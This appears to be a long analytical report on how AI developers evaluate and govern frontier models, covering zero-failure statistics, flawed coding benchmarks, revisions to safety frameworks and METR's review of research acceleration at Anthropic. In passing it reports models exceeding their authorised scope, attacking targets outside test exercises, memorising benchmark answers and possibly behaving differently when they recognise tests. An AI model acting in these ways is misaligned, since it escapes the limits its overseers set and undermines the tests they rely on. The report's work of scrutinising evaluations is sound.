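Evaluators often look for a rare failure and find none. For example, OpenAI reports that when it tested whether models would exceed their authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task, Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol without its production safeguards.

How reassuring is a zero? If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the clean runs, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

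(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean runs. The confidence level is also a choice. At 99% instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the true failure rate after 300 clean runs could still be about 1.5%.

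A reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of runs. No failures in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and no failures in 10,000 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 0.03%. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a popular product, since a model that handled 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times daily.

Three million runs might be feasible with short questions, but much less so with long tasks. METR's usual evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which would take about a day if nothing broke. At that pace, three million runs would take more than eight years.

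The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated attempts at the same task usually aren't. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third, so further attempts at those tasks would have added little information. If an evaluator runs 30 scenarios ten times each, the 300 clean results may provide little more evidence than 30 would. By the rule of three, the failure rate could then be as high as 10%.

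A more demanding assumption is that the tests resemble real use, because the rule of three covers only situations like those tested. Attackers search for a request that works rather than choosing at random, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Astra's rate was 0% in OpenAI's test, but the same model sometimes attacked targets outside the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises. The results don't contradict each other, because the tests were different, but no number of clean runs in OpenAI's test would have predicted the institute's result.

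OpenAI both built its test and reported the 0% score. Outsiders can build their own tests, as the institute did, but they would need OpenAI's scenarios and records to verify that score.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A test can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Social scientists use "construct" for a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or mathematical reasoning. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading if construct validity is low.

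Researchers can look for evidence that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two criteria from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on all the tests rise and fall together, the mathematics tests may be measuring something more general.

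For a decision about release, it matters more whether scores predict what happens in use. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this predictive and ecological validity, and asks test designers to state what decision a score is meant to inform. Leading models had beaten experts on written biology tests, but in the laboratory trial they gave novices at most modest help at the bench, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A high score on a written virology test is therefore weak evidence of what a beginner can do with a model's knowledge, even though it may be good evidence of what the model knows.

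A more basic problem is that some benchmarks have wrong answer keys. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, which OpenAI published in 2024 after engineers had screened an older collection for faults. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported on an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found material faults in 59.4% of them. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set, and OpenAI didn't audit the rest. One test accepted a solution only if it contained a function with a particular name, which the problem description didn't mention.

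Faults like this make models look worse than they are. But OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the solutions or problem descriptions from memory, which has the opposite effect. There is no reason to think the two errors cancel out.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), while a review by human engineers found 249 (34.1%). The number of tasks found to be broken therefore also depended on the review method. The engineers were more likely to object to lax tests, which let an incomplete fix pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the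 tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

These faults matter for safety because OpenAI uses coding evaluations in decisions under its safety framework. It had created one of the benchmarks and endorsed the other, and it deserves credit for publishing what was wrong with both. Outsiders could have done the same audits, since the problems and their tests were public. But public problems can end up in a model's training data, as the first audit found. METR keeps most of its tasks private to avoid this, which makes its results harder to check.

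## How do developers set, apply and revise their own standards?

A test score affects a release only if someone has decided what the score means. Frontier developers decide this in their safety frameworks, which include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Laws in California and the European Union now attach duties to these frameworks, but each company still writes its own, applies it to its own models and can change it.

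### What the three frameworks ask for

All three frameworks set out thresholds, tests and responses, but they differ in how much the wording pins down.

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all treat the automation of AI research as a danger because it could make models improve faster than anyone can check them. DeepMind's threshold once referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In *Silent Revision*, a comparison of successive versions of the frameworks, Zhu (2026) found that DeepMind later deleted the number and the dates, leaving "substantially accelerating from historical rates". DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Anthropic still uses a number, a doubling of the pace of progress, but applying it takes a good deal of interpretation. OpenAI grades dangerous abilities as High or Critical.

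The companies have also become less specific about evidence. Anthropic used to name its tests in advance. Since October 2024 it has required a reasoned case that a model is far enough below a threshold, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise false alarms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that it has contained the risk. DeepMind relies on safety cases. It once said that red-teaming "will" update a safety case, but it now says that the case "may be updated if deemed necessary". OpenAI promised in the first version of its framework to "continue to enable external research and government access". According to Zhu, the second version kept only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion.

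At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. DeepMind used to name three councils that would review its decisions, but now refers only to an "appropriate governance function". OpenAI also decides for itself which level a model has reached.

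The companies also make only limited commitments about what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. DeepMind may consider how much risk its model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose.

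These clauses make some sense, because a safeguard does less good if users can get the same help from a rival's product. But if every company may relax its safeguards when another does, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. No company can prevent this alone, but a regulator could by applying one rule to everyone.

### Claude Opus 5.5 against three thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the model's *System Card* (2026), which applies the policy, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for new ones. Anthropic also judges that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research.

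A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background but puts no number on "significantly", the same difficulty that Calder, the invented developer, had with "substantial". The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models neither demonstrated such help nor ruled it out, and proof might take a long time to get. By *treating* Opus 5.5 as over the threshold, Anthropic can add safeguards without proving that the model is dangerous. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Here Anthropic used its discretion cautiously, although the filters block some legitimate questions from biologists.

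CB-2 is much harder to reach. The model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now stands in the way of new weapons. Anthropic's footnotes explain what it has in mind:

- The weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.
- The team using the model has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.
- The model does work for which the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people.
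- "Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

This capability threshold is unusually detailed, but nobody can test it directly. Anthropic can't ask a team to design a pandemic, so it has to infer what such a team could do from the model's performance on safer tasks.

Anthropic based its conclusion about Opus 5.5 largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in it. The conclusion therefore relies on a judgement made three weeks earlier in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which found, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.

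Comparing a model with its predecessor is reasonable and avoids repeating a long investigation for every release, but a series of modest differences can add up to a large one. Someone must also decide which weaknesses are disqualifying. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic saw two limitations in that model's biology work: it checked its own work unproductively, and it misjudged the scope of tasks and over-engineered its answers. A team of PhDs, the kind CB-2 describes, might find it easier to work around such faults than a lone amateur, who might not be able to at all.

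Anthropic had changed the wording of CB-2 four months before the release. Until May 2026, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help threat actors" in general, as Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic said the new wording better tracked the threat it was worried about. Mowshowitz calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross, and he objects that Anthropic described the change as a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card, although it called the change a revision in the policy's changelog.

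Anthropic may be right that a lack of world-class expertise is the main obstacle to new weapons. But a model that halved the time a well-funded team needs to develop one, while the team still depended on its own specialist, could have crossed the old threshold and would not cross the new one. Ziosi and colleagues describe established risk management as comparing results with criteria fixed beforehand. Anthropic redefined its criterion while its models were getting better at the abilities the criterion covers.

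### How to tell whether research has doubled in speed

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it meets either of two conditions. One is that it can do the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is still far from meeting this condition.

The other way is through a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect twice the normal rate of progress, and it must be plausible that automated research is substantially responsible. A doubled rate means two years' worth of progress in one year. Progress multiplies, so doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. Suppose that in a normal year companies use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, a combined gain of

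3 × 3 = 9

Twice the normal rate of progress would then give

9 × 9 = 81

in a year, rather than 18. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. That is why its staff could report that an early version of Mythos had made them four times as productive without the company declaring the threshold crossed.

Establishing the normal rate of progress is the difficult part. Anthropic compares current progress both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. The expected rate is hypothetical, so someone has to estimate it and also decide how much of any speed-up comes from automation and how much from extra staff or computing power.

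In July, Anthropic specified that AI could triple the speed of research without crossing the threshold if progress would otherwise have slowed to a third of its usual pace. AI would then only be restoring the usual pace. Anthropic designed the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and it reasons that progress at that pace may continue without accelerating. That choice is defensible, but it means that a company could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without crossing this threshold. A separate threshold, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, does cover models that a company relies on heavily.

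Anthropic concluded that its own measurements didn't reveal a lasting, AI-caused doubling in the speed of development. The policy's test is slightly different, because it also covers a doubling that Anthropic *expects* and requires only that automation be a plausible cause. Measurements that don't show a doubling can't settle whether one is coming. Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the outside evaluators, although METR also has a competing measurement of research speed.

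When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it said that ruling out that the model had crossed the research threshold then in force had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic had gone ahead on the basis of a survey of its employees. By July he was describing the company's autonomy tests as fully saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in April and again in July, and says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

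A model that crosses this threshold becomes "highly capable" in the policy's terms. If a risk report covers such a model and leaves out important information, Anthropic must have at least one outside reviewer examine the full report. Anthropic determines whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its officers, board or trust determine whether the omissions are important. Unless the trust requests an outside review, which it can do at any time, Anthropic therefore determines whether an outsider has to check its judgement about its own model.

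### When a standard costs the developer something

Standards that a company sets for itself can constrain it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at that level. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The designation had a commercial cost, because customers would have paid for those abilities.

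Later that month OpenAI reportedly went further and dropped its plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised in internal tests.

Both episodes show that a developer will act on its own tests even when doing so is expensive. They are weaker evidence that a written standard forced it to. OpenAI still released Astra, with restrictions it designed itself. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved, and its managers could have made the same choice without a framework, especially after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. A standard binds a company only if the company would have acted differently without it, and outsiders can seldom find out whether it would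 have.

In a smaller case, Anthropic itself found that it had broken its own rules. In October 2024, after reviewing its first year under the policy, it reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed these lapses even though it judged that they posed minimal risk. It also extended the deadline to six months, arguing that the shorter interval had pushed staff to test often rather than thoroughly. That may well be true, but an outside body that had set the deadline might have asked for more staff instead.

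### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed its unilateral pledge to pause. An earlier version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. If it could show neither, Anthropic had promised to hold back, whatever its competitors did.

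Anthropic reasons that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while less careful companies continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now promises to delay only in particular circumstances. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures, and it needs time to match them. In other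 cases it says it "would strongly consider" a pause, which does not commit it to pausing.

Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with risk reports every three to six months and a public list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". If a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models make Anthropic's own less harmful by comparison, the board and the trust must approve it. This is a real check, because Anthropic has to say openly that it is going ahead even though it considers the overall danger high.

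GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, welcomes parts of the change. It argues in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not have kept. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

The answer to this dispute depends on what the unilateral pledge was for. If its purpose was to lower the world's risk directly, Anthropic's argument is strong, because one company's pause might achieve little. But a pledge can also put pressure on competitors and give a government a precedent to enforce, and it loses this value if everyone knows the company will withdraw it when it puts the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic withdrew its pledge before the competitive problem it feared had occurred, so nobody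 learned whether the company would have kept it.

### How many changes do developers announce?

Anthropic publicly explained the end of its pledge, but smaller changes are harder to notice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. Zhu considers it the most thorough assessment so far, but it scores the frameworks as they stood at one moment. Stelling and colleagues observed that without a list of changes, an outsider can't tell whether a company has adapted its framework or weakened it.

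Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to measure how often developers leave such changes out of their own accounts. Seven of the twelve developers had published at least two numbered or dated versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, treating any statement that bound the developer to a practice, however loosely, as a commitment. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company must disclose, or what follows from a result.

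Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. OpenAI, for example, disclosed in its changelog that it could now adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor, but didn't mention a new footnote under which a model derived from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures. For many changes, the developer announced that a group of commitments had changed without saying how.

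Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed. They contained 392 material changes, of which 118 went unmentioned and 134 were only partly identified. This gives two rates:

strict: (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient: 118 / 392 = 30%

The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account, so Zhu left them out of both rates. For the three companies compared here, the results were:

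| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Unidentified (strict) | Unidentified (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |

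Across all twelve revisions, developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened, removed or moved the commitment. Developers were also less open about these 230 changes. By the strict test, they failed to identify 70% of them, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu suggests that changelog writers may be keener to describe new measures, and doesn't claim that companies hid anything on purpose.

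The 75% figure depends on how changes are counted. It leaves out 173 new commitments, and including them as changes lowers the share that weakened or removed something to just under half. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened when a developer strengthened it in one respect and weakened it in another. Without these mixed cases, the figure is 70%. Every commitment has the same weight, so deleting a trivial one counts as much as deleting a promise to stop training. The unidentified share also depends on the unit of counting. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49%.

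Claude Fable 5.1 made the first coding pass under Zhu's supervision and later repeated it three times. The only human coder was Zhu, who checked the disputed cases but had also written the rules and held the hypothesis. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, then coded a sample of 50 commitments as a check.

The two models agreed closely with Zhu's codes on which changes were material, but less on whether the developer had announced them. On the second question, Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or partly announced, which affects the strict rate. The lenient rate was also unstable, because 84 changes moved from unmentioned to partly announced when Zhu re-examined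 disputed cases.

All the models came from Anthropic, so its products helped grade its own policy and those of its competitors. The grading doesn't seem to have favoured Anthropic, given the 67% for its February revision. On the sample, the two checking models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's codes, so the broad result doesn't depend on one coder. It would still be good for others to repeat the work, and Zhu has published the material they would need. Nobody has made the same calculation for safety standards in other industries, so it's unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

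### Remedies inside the company

Developers could solve part of this problem with little effort. Zhu proposes that they list every material change to a commitment and say in which direction it went. A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, provides most of this information. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline showed all five material changes, while its written summaries missed two of them by the strict test. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the February rewrite. A redline of a complete rewrite might have been almost unreadable, but readers could still have followed a list of the material changes.

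An internal audit might show whether the company follows its revised standards, which a list of the changes wouldn't. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a team, usually on the company's staff, that checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board instead of to the managers it examines. Banks and listed companies already have such teams. In an AI company, they could check models, the security and monitoring around them, and how managers make decisions.

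The checks on decision-making are the most directly relevant to safety frameworks. An auditor could check whether staff ran the promised tests on time and whether the right person approved a release. This work needs little rare expertise, and its results stay valid for longer than those of a model test. It also fills a gap, since Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in 2025 that any assurance covered compliance with safety frameworks. However, major models were coming out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit might report after three releases had gone ahead.

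An internal auditor probably would have caught Anthropic's late evaluations in 2024, but would have had little to say about the new CB-2 wording, because compliance audits don't assess the rules themselves. Zhu makes the related point that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. Anthropic has promised a third-party review about once a year, but the reviewer will check whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". An internal auditor is independent of the managers, but still reports to the board of a company with products to sell.

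Safety cases, the subject of a September 2026 proposal from OpenAI, deal more directly with the substance because a developer must set out its reasoning in steps that others can dispute. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is close to a safety case in form. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. A critic with evidence of this can identify and dispute the claims it affects without having to refute the whole report.

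A clear argument about risk can still be weak, so someone has to decide whether it is good enough. Anthropic admits that companies may differ greatly in what they consider sound risk assessment. It says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to "determine which such arguments are adequate". For now, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

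## What have outside evaluators found that developers had not reported?

Some outside evaluators have now checked Anthropic's reasoning against its private records, though they can't overrule its chief executive. Such a check can reveal a fact that the developer missed or kept to itself, show that the developer drew the wrong conclusion from what it knew, or confirm that the developer was right. If it confirms the developer's conclusion, readers no longer have to take the company's word for it.

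### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team from METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or another model can grade.

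METR's team was the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 members of staff and studied records of computing power, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data. As Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it had only Anthropic's measurements of them to analyse.

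The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by the day when most employees could first use them. In METR's main analysis the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, so Anthropic made about 23 months of its earlier progress in 12 months. Other choices gave other answers:

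| Analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 | Months of earlier progress made in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | 20 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | 17 |
| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |

The last row matters more than the confidence interval, which allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores therefore can't be used alone to tell a slight acceleration from a near-tripling, and METR relied on other evidence to settle on a factor of about two.

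METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up is a return to a more typical pace.

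The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 has a simpler cause. METR explained that it had included new models that Anthropic hadn't yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and then carried on at the old pace. Including the unreleased models, which outsiders could not have tested through products on sale, made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

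### What caused the speed-up?

METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power Anthropic used for training had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff had no agreed explanation for the faster progress that METR could check. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave these answers very little weight. The poll estimates also look high compared with a survey of 349 technical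 workers in early 2026, listed in METR's *Featured Research*, in which the median worker reported a change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work.

Even an accurate estimate wouldn't show how fast models are improving, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

METR had already tried to estimate researchers' productivity from public information. In July, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold increase in code would mean if researchers used to spend half their time coding. A standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, raises the increase in code to the power of that share:

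8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

On these assumptions, a researcher becomes about 2.8 times as productive. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. METR also pointed out a more basic problem, that AI may write longer programs to do the same job, so eight times as much code may not be eight times as much work. It said Anthropic's internal data could at least partly settle this. The November study used such data and also measured something closer to the real concern, the pace at which models improve.

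METR found that people were still doing the research with AI's help. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop further progress within 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. A shorter visit might therefore have led to a different conclusion.

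Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the project came to believe in the factor of two. Mowshowitz says that the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result surprised even well-informed specialists, which is some evidence that the study gave outsiders new information.

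### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers where those conclusions depended on the removed material. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

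Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Scripps News reported that he called the missing details commercially sensitive and said they might also show other companies how to go faster, which would add to the danger that worries METR. This argument is serious and probably true of some of the material, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell how much, because they can't see whether a redacted passage would help a competitor or merely embarrass Anthropic.

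The study had limits besides redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The result would have helped outsiders judge whether safety work was keeping up with the faster pace. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

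The public learned from the study that unreleased models were part of a faster trend, that computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and that an unpaid outside team with unusual access found it credible. But readers can't recalculate the central estimate or examine the rival explanations that METR considered in private. The study is therefore a strong second opinion, but weak evidence for a third party to build on.

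### Did METR contradict Anthropic?

In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic said that its measurements showed no lasting, AI-caused doubling in the speed of development. About six weeks later, METR reported a doubling. The two organizations were measuring different things, so both could be right.

METR's estimate describes October and includes models that Anthropic finished after the summer. It also covers acceleration from every cause, whereas Anthropic's statement concerned only acceleration caused by AI. This difference matters because the estimate is so close to a doubling. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8. On METR's central figures, Anthropic could still truthfully say that AI alone had not doubled the speed of its research.

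But the policy's own threshold is easier to cross, because automation need only be a plausible and substantial cause of the doubling, and 80% would surely count as substantial. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, read the findings alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The range of METR's main estimate is too wide to be certain of this, but the estimate makes the claim that Anthropic has not crossed the threshold much harder to defend without further evidence.

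METR disagreed more directly with Anthropic's earlier report, from August. On the same day in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the public and private versions of that report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, and it judged that the public report understated the acceleration.

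Anthropic said in its public report that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less definite in private. It put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

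METR corrected an inference and also found that Anthropic was less sure of its conclusion than the public report showed. The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it is important to know that a company thinks it may have crossed a threshold, even if it thinks it probably hasn't. An outsider with only the public version could have criticised the sentence but could not have shown that Anthropic had doubts.

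The policy leaves Anthropic to decide whether it has crossed the threshold, so METR's opinion has no formal effect on that decision. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his full statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. That analysis would need to include more than another growth rate, because the dispute is about how much doubt can remain when a company announces that it has not crossed a threshold.

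### The survey of 16 employees

METR had raised a similar objection earlier in the year. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that, with most of the autonomy tests saturated, this argument rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

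METR (2026) found that Anthropic had also summarised the survey incorrectly, by counting one person's missing answer as a negative one. In a survey of 16 people, each answer accounts for about six percentage points. The mistake made the evidence look slightly more complete than it was, and readers of the published summary could not have noticed it. It doesn't show that the model was more capable than Anthropic believed.

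METR's more important objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could replace a researcher. A model that can't do a junior employee's job might still let 100 senior employees work much faster. METR recommended a larger survey with differently framed questions and more detailed answers, supported by other kinds of evidence. Its November study found roughly the pattern it had warned about, in which people work faster with AI and keep their jobs.

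The usefulness of these reviews depends heavily on what the reviewers can see. Anthropic showed METR drafts of a 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk with and without redactions, which let METR judge what the public version left out (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Sabotage risk is the risk that a model might secretly undermine its users or developer. METR warned that its methods wouldn't have worked against a developer trying to game the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report for Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear, but criticized the strength of the reasoning in several places.

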